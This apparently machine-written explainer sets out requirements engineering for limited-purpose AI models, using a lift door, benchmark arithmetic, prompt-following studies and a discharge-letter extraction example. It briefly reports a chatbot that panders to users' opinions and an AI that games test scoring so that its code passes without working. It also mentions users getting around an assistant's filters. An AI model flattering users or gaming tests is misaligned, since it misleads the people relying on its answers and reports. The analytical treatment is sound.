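# Requirements Engineering for Limited-Purpose AI Models

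## What is a limited-purpose model, and what are requirements for one?

A limited-purpose model is an AI model that its developers build, and its users accept, for one stated task or a small set of tasks. Examples include spam filters and programs that read handwritten postcodes on envelopes. A general-purpose model, such as the large language model behind a chat assistant, can perform many different tasks, most of which nobody listed when building it. Requirements engineering is the part of software and systems engineering that involves working out what a system has to achieve and stating it precisely enough for somebody to check the result.

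Some AI safety researchers claim that engineers can specify, test and secure a model with a short list of tasks in ways they cannot for a model with no such list. A practical objection is that a general-purpose model inside a well-specified application may do the same work more cheaply, since nobody has to build a new model for each job. Comparing these positions requires clear definitions, because people tend to use the terms for limited models loosely.

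### Small, narrowly trained, restricted in use

A small language model runs at low cost or on local hardware. A familiar example is a chat model that works on a phone without an internet connection. Such a model is still general-purpose, because it can translate a menu, write a birthday verse and explain a tax form, though perhaps badly.

Narrow training concerns what a model learned from. Developers train a spam filter, for example, on messages labelled "spam" or "not spam", and it outputs only a score, whatever the email says. The *Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda from a conference in Singapore, similarly defines narrow intelligence as the ability to accomplish goals in a narrow domain such as chess. A narrowly trained model can still be very large if the task is hard.

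Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of the wanted task, produces a model that is hard to classify as either limited-purpose or general-purpose. If a hospital fine-tunes a general language model on discharge letters, the model writes better discharge letters but can probably still write verse.

Restricting how a model is used does not change the model itself. A bank's customer-service assistant may well be a general-purpose model with written instructions to discuss only accounts and cards, plus a filter on its inputs and outputs. Tegmark and colleagues distinguish an AI model from an AI system, which combines one or more models with other components such as interfaces and content filters. By these definitions, such an assistant is a limited-purpose system containing a general-purpose model. A customer who gets around the instructions and the filter can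 access all the model's other capabilities.

A model is limited-purpose if somebody wrote down the task, built the model for it and accepted the model on that basis. Any other ability counts as a defect or an accident. The spam filter qualifies easily. The hospital's letter-writer also qualifies if the hospital treats it that way, but its many other abilities would then count as defects.

### Requirements engineering

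Requirements engineers find out what people need, write it down, check it, and manage the changes that follow. A lift in a small apartment block can illustrate all four tasks.

The owner says "the doors must be safe", which is too vague to build from. The engineers talk to the residents and a lift mechanic and arrive at more specific requirements: the car must not move while the doors are open, the doors must not close on a person, and the car must come when somebody calls it. They write these down, look for gaps and contradictions, and take them back to the people who asked for them.

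That last check needs knowledge of the setting, as the literature survey *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025) explains. An engineer who has never met a lift mechanic may not know that a mechanic can bridge the door switch with wire to run the car during a repair. The setting can also change. If a care home takes over the building and the new residents walk slowly, a door timing that used to be right becomes wrong, although nobody has touched the controller.

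### Domain assumptions, specification, requirements

In "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (1997), Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson gave the field its standard account of how these statements fit together. They begin by distinguishing the environment from the machine. *Terminology*, a glossary for a software course at the University of Waterloo, summarizes their definitions. The environment is the part of the real world relevant to the project, and the machine is the computer-based thing that the project will build and connect to the environment.

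A requirement (R) states what people want to be true in the environment once the machine is running. A domain assumption (K, for knowledge) states what is true of the environment anyway, machine or no machine. A specification (S) states how the machine must behave at its inputs and outputs, where it touches the environment. The work is sound when

K, S ⊢ R

which reads: from the domain assumptions and the specification together, the requirements follow. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, teach this to students as the "Zave–Jackson Validation Formula".

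The lift controller cannot see the doors and cannot feel the car move. It reads a signal from a switch on the doors, and it turns the power to the hoist motor on and off. So:

- R: the car moves only while the doors are shut.
- S: the controller powers the motor only while the door-switch signal is on.
- K1: the signal is on only while the doors are shut.
- K2: the car moves only while the motor has power, because a brake grips as soon as the power goes.

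If the car is moving, then the motor has power (K2), so the signal is on (S), so the doors are shut (K1). R therefore holds. The software ensures only the step from power to signal, while the switch and the brake ensure the other two.

If the mechanic leaves the wire in place, K1 is false, and the car travels with its doors open even though the controller still meets its specification. Debugging the controller will not find the fault. K2 is slightly false in any real lift, because the car coasts for a moment after the power is cut. The engineers can fix this by adding a clause to S that makes the controller wait one second after cutting the power before it opens the doors, but they must then assume that the car always stops within that second.

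A controller that never powers the motor also satisfies R, because the car then never moves with its doors open. Only the other requirement, that the car comes when somebody calls it, rules out this controller. A language model that refuses every request is safe in the same way. K and S must also be consistent with each other, because any statement, including R, follows from a contradiction.

Zave, in her own account of the paper, says that for requirements the environment is "the only thing", not just the most important thing. The lift example supports this, since R mentions a car and some doors but no software. This is also why Zave and Jackson care so much about what the words refer to. They call an informal description of what a basic term means in the environment a designation. For example, "shut" could mean that the door panels touch along their whole height, or that they are within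 a finger's width of each other. If the maker of the switch had the second meaning in mind, a resident could injure a finger.

### Verification and validation

Verification checks that the machine meets its specification, while validation checks that meeting the specification would serve the need it was written for. Tegmark and colleagues associate verification with the traditional question "did I build the system right?" and validation with "did I build the right system?"

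An engineer can verify the lift controller on a workbench, without a lift, by turning the signal off and checking whether the power goes off. The controller with the bridged switch passes this test. To validate the controller, the engineer has to go to the shaft, check whether K1 and K2 hold there, and ask the residents whether R leaves out something they need.

### What machine learning changes

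The doors must also not close on a person. A light beam across the doorway detects most people but misses a dog lead or a small hand held high. So suppose the owner installs a camera and an image model that outputs "clear" or "blocked".

Engineers cannot define a blocked doorway in terms of pixel values, so developers collect tens of thousands of photographs, label each one, and train the model until its outputs match the labels. The written specification is then only a sentence long, and the labelled photographs supply the rest. If no photograph shows a wheelchair's footrest at the edge of the frame, the specification omits that case. If two people labelled the same trailing coat differently, the specification contains a contradiction that no reader of the written document will find. Tegmark and colleagues list three things that safety training relies on: a valid specification, a learning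 signal such as labels or rewards, and a dataset broad enough to learn from.

A measured error rate also replaces a yes-or-no rule, because nobody can promise that the model will never miss an obstruction. The specification can require that the model output "clear" for at most 1 in 10,000 images of a blocked doorway from the operating domain. The operating domain is the stated range of inputs and conditions in which the model must meet its specification. In this example, it covers images of this doorway taken by this camera with the lights on. Adding a test method and a confidence level turns the threshold into an acceptance criterion, which the model must meet before use.

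A rate in S gives only a rate in R, and that rate depends on the domain assumptions. Suppose the doors start to close on something 20 times a day. The expected number of misses is then 20 × 1/10,000 = 0.002 a day, or about one in 500 days. If obstructed closings rise to 100 a day when the care home moves in, the same model, with the same test results, would miss about once in 100 days.

Even that calculation makes the model look better than it is, because an average doesn't show where the errors fall. Suppose the model misses every white walking stick and nothing else, and only one in 20,000 of the blocked doorways in the test images contains one. The model would easily pass the test. But if a resident who walks with a white stick then moves in, the doors may close on that person every day.

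Another hazard of training towards a score is that a system can score well without meeting the need behind the score. Tegmark and colleagues describe a chatbot that learns to pander to its users' opinions because its training rewarded answers that users approved of, and an AI system that exploited weaknesses in the scoring of its programming work, so that its solutions passed the tests without solving the problems. In Zave and Jackson's scheme, both systems did well against the specification that their training expressed, and the fault lies in the domain assumption, probably never written down, that a high score means the need is satisfied.

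A careful team could write such assumptions down for the camera, because it covers one doorway and is used to answer one question about it. The team would begin the requirements document with the intended use, meaning the purpose, users and setting for which they build and accept the model. They would then specify what should happen with an out-of-scope input, one that lies outside the operating domain or asks for something other than the intended use, such as an image from a lens covered with tape. They might also list an excluded capability, an ability that the model must not have. For example, the residents could reasonably insist that the model be unable to tell one of them from another. An assurance case would then combine the test results and the evidence for the assumptions into a structured argument that the system meets a stated claim in a stated setting. Much of this document is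 hard even to begin for a general-purpose model, because nobody has a list of its tasks.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

One reason to limit a model's purpose is to make the model easier to specify. The *Singapore Consensus* offers another reason, related to control. It came out of an April 2025 meeting where more than 100 participants from 11 countries discussed priorities for technical research on AI safety. Tegmark and colleagues hold that risk generally rises with a system's autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope) and intelligence (competence at the task).

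The systems that are hardest to align or control combine intelligence, autonomy and generality. Their examples each lack at least one of these properties. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting how proteins fold, has high intelligence in one domain but neither autonomy nor generality. A robotic lawn mower has high autonomy but little intelligence or generality. They write that both are easy to control. A hypothetical self-driving car that outperformed every human driver would have high autonomy and high intelligence, but they judge its risk of escaping human control to be negligible because its generality is low.

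This argument rests on examples rather than measurements, and it covers only loss of control. A self-driving car can injure someone even if it will never seize a data centre. Elsewhere in the agenda, Tegmark and colleagues note that a car that has learned to drive safely among human drivers may be unsafe among other self-driving cars, because they behave differently. In the terms of the lift example, K has changed. Low generality may therefore make a system easier to control without making it meet its requirements.

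The 2025 edition drew a research direction from each property. For generality, it proposed "de-generalised (domain-scoped) systems" and named two methods, unlearning and domain distillation. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it loses a chosen ability or body of knowledge. Distillation trains a smaller model to reproduce a larger model's outputs on chosen inputs. If those inputs all come from one domain, the smaller model should learn mainly that domain.

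A second meeting, in May 2026, led to a new edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026). It keeps the diagram and the examples, but the entry on generality is now headed "machine unlearning". The entry covers suppressing a model's capabilities in specific high-risk domains, such as knowledge of biological hazards, and no longer includes domain distillation.

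The change is substantial because a domain-scoped system has only the abilities on a list, whereas unlearning removes the listed abilities and leaves a model that is otherwise still general-purpose. The new edition also explicitly excludes narrow systems such as self-driving cars. Its entry on intelligence comes closer to the idea of a limited-purpose model. Casper and Mindermann observe there that many everyday tasks do not need state-of-the-art intelligence, and call for ways to match a system's intelligence to the difficulty and danger of its use.

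### How experts rate the research

In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security, and 53 rated at least one area. Respondents rated importance from 1 to 5 by how strongly they agreed that solving an area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic impact. They rated tractability by how strongly they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues then ranked the 76 areas with enough answers by multiplying average importance by average tractability.

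None of the 105 areas is the building of limited-purpose models. These are the nearest:

| Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Rank of 76 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building verifiable and robust AI architectures | 3.92 (12) | 3.33 (12) | 45 |
| Formal verification of AI systems | 3.82 (11) | 3.09 (11) | 54 |
| Limiting models' ability to perform harmful tasks | 3.60 (5) | 2.80 (5) | 62 |
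| Targeted modification of language-model behaviour, including unlearning | 3.00 (4) | 3.00 (5) | 67 |

The area on limiting harmful abilities comes closest to this topic, since it covers ways of constraining what a model can learn to do during initial training. Its low rating is weak evidence because there were only five raters, so a two-point change by one of them would shift the average by 0.4. The raters also disagreed about this area more than about all but three others, and they disagreed most about verifiable architectures. Safety research on systems other than language models, including robots and machine vision, received too few answers to be rated, although many limited-purpose models are used in such systems.

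The answers also date from December 2024 to March 2025. Casper and Mindermann now report emerging research in which carefully selecting the initial training data builds strong safeguards against harmful capabilities, so the tractability score of 2.80 may already be too pessimistic.

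## Why are general-purpose models hard to specify?

The team with the lift camera could state the camera's operating domain in a sentence, but nobody can do that for a general-purpose model. People will use the model to draft contracts, mark homework or ask about a rash, and most of them decide what they want from it only after the developer has finished it.

One argument is that a general-purpose model is hard to specify because it has no stated purpose. Without a purpose, nobody can say which inputs and conditions the model has to handle, so it has no operating domain. Without an operating domain, nobody can say which test questions would be representative. If the test questions don't represent any particular use, the share the model answers correctly is weak evidence of how well it would perform in any use. Several authors have each developed part of this argument, but they would probably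 not all accept the same conclusion.

### From purpose to pass rate

*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) draws on system safety, a branch of engineering that looks for hazards across a whole system, including its operators and procedures. Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of the field, described what she called the curse of flexibility. Software has no physical limit comparable to the strength of steel in a bridge, so its designers keep adding functions, and when something goes wrong they tend to add more software rather than revisit the design. They are limited only by how much people can understand. Leveson thinks the worst problems arise when no one knows what the software is meant to do, or even what it must never do.

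Dobbe considers generative AI the epitome of this curse because nobody can yet explain the inner workings of a large model, and because companies build their products on a model that somebody else developed, which separates the programmers from the people who know the setting. The first reason also applies to limited-purpose models, since a large network that only reads X-rays may be just as hard to inspect. The second reason is stronger, because a hospital that orders an X-ray model from outside has to say what it wants, whereas the developer of a general-purpose model starts work without any such order.

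Dobbe applied Leveson's lesson to AI in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). He also co-wrote *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?* (2024), which extends the lesson to general-purpose language models. Leveson's work and these two papers therefore count as one line of reasoning, which relies on the history of accidents with conventional software.

The link between purpose and operating domain comes from *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023), a paper for the security firm Trail of Bits. Heidy Khlaaf borrows the idea of an operating domain from automated driving, where a car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets or in snow. General models have no stated domain, and Khlaaf argues that this makes evaluating their risk "intractable", because they have too many applications,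 each with its own risks. She contrasts this with aviation, where the authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular airworthiness requirements and have no procedure for certifying a "generic" vehicle.

Khlaaf proposes a separate risk assessment for each intended use. The description of the domain should cover the application, the people involved (including those whom the output concerns), the ways harm could enter, protected characteristics such as age and disability, and the assets at stake. How much a fault matters can depend heavily on the use. For example, a wrong date that is a nuisance in a travel blog is dangerous in a vaccination record. Khlaaf finds it intractable to evaluate a model with no application attached, but she doesn't object to general models as such.

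A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) argues that even a broad benchmark cannot cover every use, and so cannot make up for the missing domain. The title comes from a children's book in which Grover, a Muppet, visits a museum that supposedly holds everything in the world. After visiting "The Carrot Room" and "The Tall Hall", he opens a door marked "Everything Else" and finds himself outdoors.

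Raji and colleagues examine two benchmarks that researchers had treated as general. ImageNet is a huge collection of labelled photographs, which one of its creators described as an attempt to map the entire world of objects. About 45% of the images in its 2011 version came from the United States, and about 1% each from China and India. GLUE is a set of English-language tests for "general language understanding". Its creators began with 30 proposals from an informal survey of colleagues and dropped many of them for practical reasons, such as licensing problems and awkward formats. Either collection may be a good test of what it contains, but a sample can only represent a defined population, and nobody has defined "language understanding" in a way that allows a fair sample.

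AI benchmarking began with much narrower aims. In the 1980s, researchers on speech recognition and machine translation started to compete on shared data, and they could ask whether the test resembled the job. Raji and colleagues want benchmarks to return to such well-scoped tasks, and they suggest audits and error analysis for broader questions. Models have improved enormously since 2021, but higher scores do not resolve an objection about what the scores measure. *Generative AI in Systems Engineering* (2026) similarly objects that most benchmarks do not match specific engineering tasks.

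Some arithmetic shows what this does to a pass rate. Suppose a test has 900 general-knowledge questions and 100 questions about medicine leaflets, and a model gets 99% of the former and 60% of the latter right. Its overall pass rate is

0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.951

or about 95%. A quiz publisher who uses the model will see 99%, and a pharmacy that uses it only for leaflets will see 60%. In general, if a share uᵢ of somebody's questions falls into category i, and the model's pass rate in that category is pᵢ, then the pass rate in use is the sum of all the uᵢpᵢ. Testing can establish the pᵢ for the categories that it includes. The uᵢ depend on the use. Until somebody states the use, the result could lie anywhere between the best and the worst pᵢ, and a category missing from the test has no pᵢ at all.

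A developer can help by publishing the results for each category. The pharmacy could then calculate its own overall score, but it would first have to state its use. It would also have to decide what score is good enough. Raji and colleagues quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who notes that 80% accuracy may satisfy a botanist who sorts irises, but somebody about to eat a wild mushroom might want 99% or more.

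Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres (2024) argue in the abstract of their paper that standard engineering principles are enough to evaluate a system with a specific application, but that nobody can appropriately test an undefined system like "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for safety. Most of the paper concerns the ideas behind the pursuit of AGI, which they connect to eugenics. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, they end by encouraging researchers to build well-defined and well-scoped systems. Their claim is more convincing about AGI, which has no agreed definition, than about a model already on sale, which buyers can at least test on the inputs that matter to them.

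### Published specifications of behaviour

Developers of general-purpose models do publish specifications of a sort. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for the Claude models describe how the companies want their models to behave, whatever the task.

Some rules for a general-purpose model are quite easy to test. The Model Spec, for example, includes rules about whose instructions take priority when the company deploying the model and the user want different things. A tester can write several hundred such conflicts and count how often the model follows the right instruction. Testers can check flat prohibitions in the same way. Passages about honesty, tone or good judgement are harder to test because two careful readers may disagree about whether an answer complies. *Specifications* (Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues, 2024) discusses this problem in connection with Constitutional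 AI, Anthropic's method of training a model with a written list of rules. The paper describes verifying that an output followed such rules as particularly challenging, because most of them are not formal.

Even if a model complied perfectly with its developer's specification, a pharmacy using it would still have most of its work to do. In Zave and Jackson's scheme, K, S ⊢ R, domain knowledge K and a specification S must together entail the requirements R. The developer has supplied a general S. The pharmacy still needs an R, such as "no patient receives another patient's dosage", and a K about its own staff, patients and records. It then has to check whether the developer's S, combined with K, is enough to satisfy R. A document that covers every task will rarely mention dosage labels. The count of correctly resolved conflicts is also a pass rate over situations that a tester chose, so the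 arithmetic about uses applies to it.

Khlaaf would add that complying with a specification is different from being safe. She classes "value alignment", the effort to make AI systems act on human values, as a system requirement because it expresses what somebody wants the system to do. Safety, in her sense, concerns the harm a system can cause, including when it does exactly what its makers wanted. Dobbe gives the example of facial recognition, which may work very accurately for somebody who uses it to persecute a minority. A published specification is still useful because it lets outsiders show that a behaviour is a fault by the developer's own standard, which they could not do if the developer kept its intentions private.

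### Specifying the parts

Stoica and colleagues agree that specification is hard because language models are general and ordinary language is ambiguous. They are more hopeful about specifying the parts of a system built on such models. Their main distinction is between a statement specification, which describes what a task should accomplish, and a solution specification, which describes how to check an output.

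The equation in "solve x³ − x = 0" both states the task and provides a way to check the answer, because anyone can substitute an answer such as x = 1 and get 1 − 1 = 0. "What is the longest river in the world?" states the task clearly, but a person who needs to ask may not notice that "the Mississippi" is wrong. "Write a poem about a white horse in Shakespeare's style" neither states the task precisely nor provides a way to check the result, and the person asking may not know what a good poem looks like until they see one.

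The same general model could receive all three requests, so the ambiguity belongs to the task, and a model without a purpose can still have uses that are possible to specify. Stoica and colleagues also address the worry that a language model can give different answers to the same question. A specification can be unambiguous even when the system it describes is random. Engineers specify queues this way. In the standard model, if customers arrive at random at an average rate λ and the counter serves them at an average rate μ, the average time a customer spends there is 1/(μ − λ). Engineers can't predict how long one customer will spend there, but they can check the average by timing enough customers.

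Their practical proposals mostly turn an open task into checkable ones. A system can ask what the user means by "How long does it take to go from Venice to Paris?", since there is a Venice in California and a Paris in Texas. Developers can require a fixed output format, or split the planning of a holiday in Rome into smaller tasks and check the plane reservation separately. They can also write postconditions, which are tests every output must pass. A minimum price rule, for example, would have caught the offer when a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot agreed to sell a customer a late-model car for $1.

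Such a rule catches only what its author thought of. The chatbot could still promise free servicing for life in a correctly formatted reply. Stoica and colleagues acknowledge that a format check tests mostly an output's form and little of its meaning, and that individually correct steps may be inconsistent with one another or leave something out. When a check fails, the cause is also hard to find, because even someone with full access to a model's parameters cannot tell which of them produced the error. They argue that this approach could work, but their paper is a research agenda with examples and does not measure how well it works.

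### Leaving the model general and specifying the application

Developers can go further and write no specification for the model at all. Suppose the pharmacy belongs to a chain that receives thousands of written messages a day and uses a general-purpose model to sort them into four groups: repeat prescriptions, opening hours, complaints and urgent medical questions. The surrounding software accepts only those four labels and passes anything else to staff. The requirement is that anybody with an urgent question hears from a pharmacist within ten minutes. The operating domain is messages in English from this chain's customers, and the test set is a random sample of last year's messages, which pharmacists labelled.

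An application built on a general-purpose model has a purpose, a domain, a representative test set and a meaningful pass rate, even though the model itself is unchanged. The model can still do unrelated tasks, such as writing sonnets, but the software will not deliver the results to customers. On this view, the purpose belongs to the application, so it was a mistake to look for one in the model.

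Dobbe's own premises support this reply. He holds that safety is a property of a whole system in its setting, so no model can be safe in isolation. This applies to limited-purpose models too. He also holds that a safe system can contain unreliable parts. Airlines can tolerate AI weather forecasts that are sometimes wrong, because real-time measurements correct them and pilots train for sudden changes in the weather. By the same reasoning, an unreliable general model could presumably be part of a safe pharmacy. Khlaaf's advice to assess each use separately also allows for this.

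Dobbe calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron and suggests that less complex models may be more logical in many safety-critical settings. He reasons that engineers have to start from the safety requirements of the whole system and translate them into requirements for each component, which they can't do without some idea of how the component can go wrong. A forecasting model can be wrong about the weather, and pilots can prepare for that. But nobody has a complete list of the ways a general model that writes freely to patients can go wrong. It can give the wrong dose, mention a branch that does not exist, or talk somebody out of calling an ambulance.

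This objection is strong for the model that writes to patients but much weaker for the sorter, because the software limits the sorter's possible errors to a wrong label or a needless referral to the staff. Whether the reply succeeds therefore depends on the interface. A general model restricted to four labels is about as easy to specify as a purpose-built classifier. It becomes harder to specify as the application gives it more freedom to write text or operate other software.

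Some differences remain even for the sorter. As with the bank's assistant, an attacker who gets past the software has access to the whole model, and a purpose-built classifier might be cheaper or more accurate. The chain also depends on an easily overlooked domain assumption that the model stays the same after testing. Suppliers of hosted models sometimes change them without telling their customers.

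### How well do instructions bind a general model?

For the many applications without a four-label interface, developers write a prompt, instructions in ordinary language that the model receives with each request, and rely on the model to follow it. The prompt serves as the specification, and it's usually incomplete. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured what happens to requirements that developers state and to those they leave out.

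Yang and colleagues chose three tasks: explaining computer code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. For each task, they collected 20 plausible requirements from published prompts, brainstorming by a language model and an analysis of errors in models' outputs. Human annotators picked out the requirements they considered important. The researchers then wrote prompts that each stated 10 of the 20 requirements, ran them on three models, and checked every output against all 20 with short programs or another language model. People who reviewed a sample of that model's verdicts agreed with 95.6% of them.

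The models often met requirements that the prompt left out. In 41.1% of cases, they did so more than 98% of the time. They did best on format requirements (70.7%) and much worse on conditional ones (22.9%), such as a weather warning that only some trips need. This is a problem for safety, because many safety requirements concern unusual conditions. On average, models met a requirement 22.6% less often when the prompt left it out.

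Model behavior on unstated requirements also changed between versions. Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3. After an update, performance fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. Given the same prompts, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce text that a reader could skim. A developer who had tested the May version and liked the results would have had no reason to ask for skimmable text in the prompt.

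The obvious solution is to state everything, but this caused trouble of its own:

| Requirements stated in one prompt | Average share met |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% |
| 19, GPT-4o | 85.0% |
| 19, Llama 3.3 | 79.7% |

An average of 85.0% means that a typical GPT-4o answer broke almost three of its 19 requirements (19 × 0.15 = 2.85). If the failures were independent, which they surely are not, fewer than one answer in 20 would have met them all. Some requirements conflicted with each other, but others were met less often for no obvious reason. The rate at which GPT-4o followed an instruction to use analogies and examples fell by 81.3%. Yang and colleagues got better results by searching automatically for the best wording, or for the best subset of requirements to state. Their two methods raised the average share met by 4.8%, and the one that chose a subset also shortened the prompts by more than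 40%.

The models in this experiment date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones probably handle 19 instructions better. The prompts were artificial, and no working developers took part. The finding about updates may hold for longer, because unstated preferences can shift whenever a supplier retrains a model, however capable it is. A company can avoid part of that problem by running its own fixed copy of a general model instead of renting one. The pharmacy chain can also protect itself by repeating its test on last year's messages before it accepts each new version.

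Instructions matter more when the model is an agent, which takes actions such as running programs or changing files. Its specification must then include an authorised scope, which states what systems it may access and for what purposes. A prompt can state that scope, but an agent that overlooks one instruction among many may exceed it. An application can enforce part of the scope from outside the model, for example by not giving the agent the password for the patient records. This protection works even if the model does not follow its instructions, but errors in the enforcing software or the list of permissions can weaken it.

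## What should the requirements for a limited-purpose model say?

Yang and colleagues found that general-purpose models are less likely to meet a requirement when the prompt leaves it out. The developers of a limited-purpose model have only one job to describe, so they can try to list all its requirements before they build anything. A constructed example with invented numbers shows what the list might contain.

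When a patient leaves hospital, the hospital sends a discharge letter to their family doctor. A group of medical practices receives 100 such letters a day, with 8 medicines in each, and its pharmacists type all 800 medicines into the patients' records. They want a model to extract the drug, dose and frequency of each medicine, so they only have to check the entries against the letter. The chief pharmacist asks for a model that is "accurate on all letters".

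### From a wish to a testable clause

No test could show that a model is accurate on all letters. "All letters" includes letters in Polish, doctors' handwritten letters and coffee-stained letters. "Accurate" is just as vague. If a letter says "two 5 mg tablets" and the model outputs "5 mg", the number is in the letter but the dose is wrong.

An engineer would take these problems back to the pharmacists and write down what they decide. "All letters" might become "typed discharge letters in English from the three local hospitals". "Accurate" would become a separate limit for each type of error. For doses, the pharmacists might decide that an entry is wrong if a patient who followed it would take a different amount of the drug each time. They also have to say who decides what the letter means, how to choose the test letters and how sure they want to be of the result. The wish then becomes:

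"Fewer than 1 in 1,000 extracted entries have a wrong dose, with 95% confidence, when tested on a random sample of letters from the operating domain against the correct doses established by two pharmacists."

This is Clause 4 of the requirements document below. It is much narrower than the wish, so other clauses need to cover what it leaves out.

### The need and the intended use

The document starts with the intended use. Pharmacists at these practices use the model to draft entries for patients' records, and they check every entry against the letter before approving it. Anyone who later wants to send the entries straight to patients will therefore need a new document. The document states the need in two clauses.

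- Clause 1: In patients' records, fewer than 1 in 10,000 medicines have a dose that differs from the letter.
- Clause 2: On average, pharmacists spend at most half as long on a letter as they would if they typed everything.

Engineers usually call every numbered clause a requirement. In Zave and Jackson's stricter sense, only Clauses 1 and 2 are requirements, because they describe records and pharmacists rather than the model. Most of the other clauses belong to the specification. Clause 2 rules out a model that satisfies Clause 1 simply by returning every letter unread.

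The engineer should also ask which parts of the job need a trained model. Doctors write "twice daily", "BD" and "b.d." for the same thing, and a programmer can list such variants in a table. If somebody can write a rule out in full, it is usually better to implement it as ordinary code, which is easier to check than a trained model. In this example, the model only has to find the right words in the letter, and ordinary code does the rest.

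### The operating domain and the permitted outputs

Czarnecki's *Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* lists the conditions that typically define a self-driving car's operating domain: time of day, type of road, geographic area, traffic and weather. For discharge letters, the corresponding conditions might be the sender, the language, the quality of the scan and the age of the patient. The practices settle on typed letters in English from the three hospitals, scanned at 200 dots per inch or better, for patients of any age. A person or a program can check each condition when a letter arrives. "Clearly written letters" would be a poor condition because two pharmacists might disagree about whether a letter qualifies.

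The next clause says what may come out.

- Clause 3: For each medicine that the patient should take after leaving hospital, the model outputs one entry, consisting of a drug, a dose and a frequency that it copies from the letter. Its only other permitted output is a referral, which returns the letter to a pharmacist to type by hand.

Because the model may only copy, a simple program can check that every word of an entry occurs in the letter. This check is an example of a partial specification. A complete specification would determine exactly one correct output for every letter, and anybody who could write it as a program would not need to train a model. A partial specification rules out some outputs and leaves the others open. If f is the model, it often has the form:

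for every letter x, if x satisfies P, then x and f(x) together satisfy Q.

Here P could be "x is a typed letter in English" and Q could be "every word in the output occurs in x". This rule applies to every typed English letter, whereas a labelled example gives the right answer for only one.

Necessary conditions and sufficient conditions are another form of partial specification. For example, a word must be in the national list of medicines to count as a medicine that the patient should take. This condition is not sufficient, because "aspirin" may appear in "allergic to aspirin". Suppose one hospital prints a table headed "Medicines to continue". Being in that table is sufficient but not necessary, because doctors sometimes add a medicine in the closing paragraph. A model is needed only for words that meet the necessary condition but not the sufficient one.

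A rule can also say how the output should respond when the input changes. *Invariance* means that a certain change to the input leaves the output the same, and *equivariance* means that it changes the output in a corresponding way. For example, a new surname for the patient should leave every entry as it was, while changing "5 mg" to "10 mg" should change that dose and nothing else. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) gives a formal version of the first kind of rule for networks that choose the label with the highest score. Let D be a set of inputs and A a selection of their features. Then, for all x and x′ in D,

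if xᵢ = xᵢ′ for every i in A, then f(x) and f(x′) have the same top-scoring label.

In other words, within D the label depends only on the features in A. If A is the list of medicines, the rest of the letter must not affect the label. That rule would be too strict for real discharge letters, because a later paragraph may include "stop the ramipril for two weeks". The engineer has to either leave such letters out of D or weaken the rule.

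Developers can use the same rule to find labelled letters that break it, which probably contain labelling mistakes, and to make new training letters by changing the surnames in old ones. The finished software can also use the rule to check every output as it appears.

Such rules are limited by the words available to state them. Nobody can define "a medicine that the patient should take" in terms of the characters on a page, so these rules can't require every entry to be for one. A model could satisfy the copying rule on every letter and still list the warfarin that the doctor has just stopped. The practices therefore also need to limit how often the model makes errors that no rule can catch.

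### Error types and tolerated rates

Berry (2022), in *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a way to specify a system when nobody can write down the rule for its task. The specification consists of the measures people use to evaluate the system, the values of those measures they will accept, and the facts about its use that justify those values. For a system that learns from data, the specification also includes the data.

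Berry compares two systems that find stop signs in photographs. One collects pictures for training the other, which works inside a self-driving car. Suppose 200 of 1,000 photographs contain a stop sign, and the collecting system returns 400 photographs, of which 190 contain one. Its recall, the share of the stop-sign photographs that it finds, is 190/200 = 95%. Its precision, the share of the photographs it returns that contain a stop sign, is 190/400 = 47.5%. More than half of the photographs it returns are wrong, but that hardly matters, because people can check 400 photographs faster than 1,000. The same precision would be dangerous in the car, since it would brake for signs that aren't there and the driver behind might run into it. The two systems could have identical code, training data and scores, and only one would be acceptable.

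Berry suggests basing the acceptable values on human performance. Several experts do the task, and their average recall and precision become the thresholds for the machine. Berry argues that a car that matches people on both measures will have no more accidents than they do. That doesn't quite follow, because accidents also depend on which signs the car misses, and a person who overlooks a stop sign may still notice a lorry coming from the left. But the human averages are a useful starting point, particularly where people already do the job.

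The letter model resembles the system that collects photographs, because a person checks its output. The practices can therefore work backwards from the errors they will tolerate in the records. If r is the tolerated rate in the records and pharmacists catch a share c of the model's errors, then the model's own error rate e must satisfy

e × (1 − c) ≤ r, or e ≤ r / (1 − c).

Clause 1 sets r at 1 in 10,000 for wrong doses. If pharmacists catch 90% of wrong doses, 10% get through, so the limit for the model is 0.0001/0.1 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000.

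- Clause 4: On a random sample of letters from the operating domain, fewer than 1 in 1,000 extracted entries have a wrong dose, with 95% confidence. The other errors stay within the limits in the table.

To fill in the table, the pharmacists estimate that, compared with a wrong dose, a wrong drug is twice as harmful and a wrong frequency is half as harmful. They then set r so that each type of error adds the same expected harm.

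| Error | Tolerated in records | Share that pharmacists catch | Limit for the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug | 1 in 20,000 | 90% | 1 in 2,000 |
| Wrong dose | 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 1 in 1,000 |
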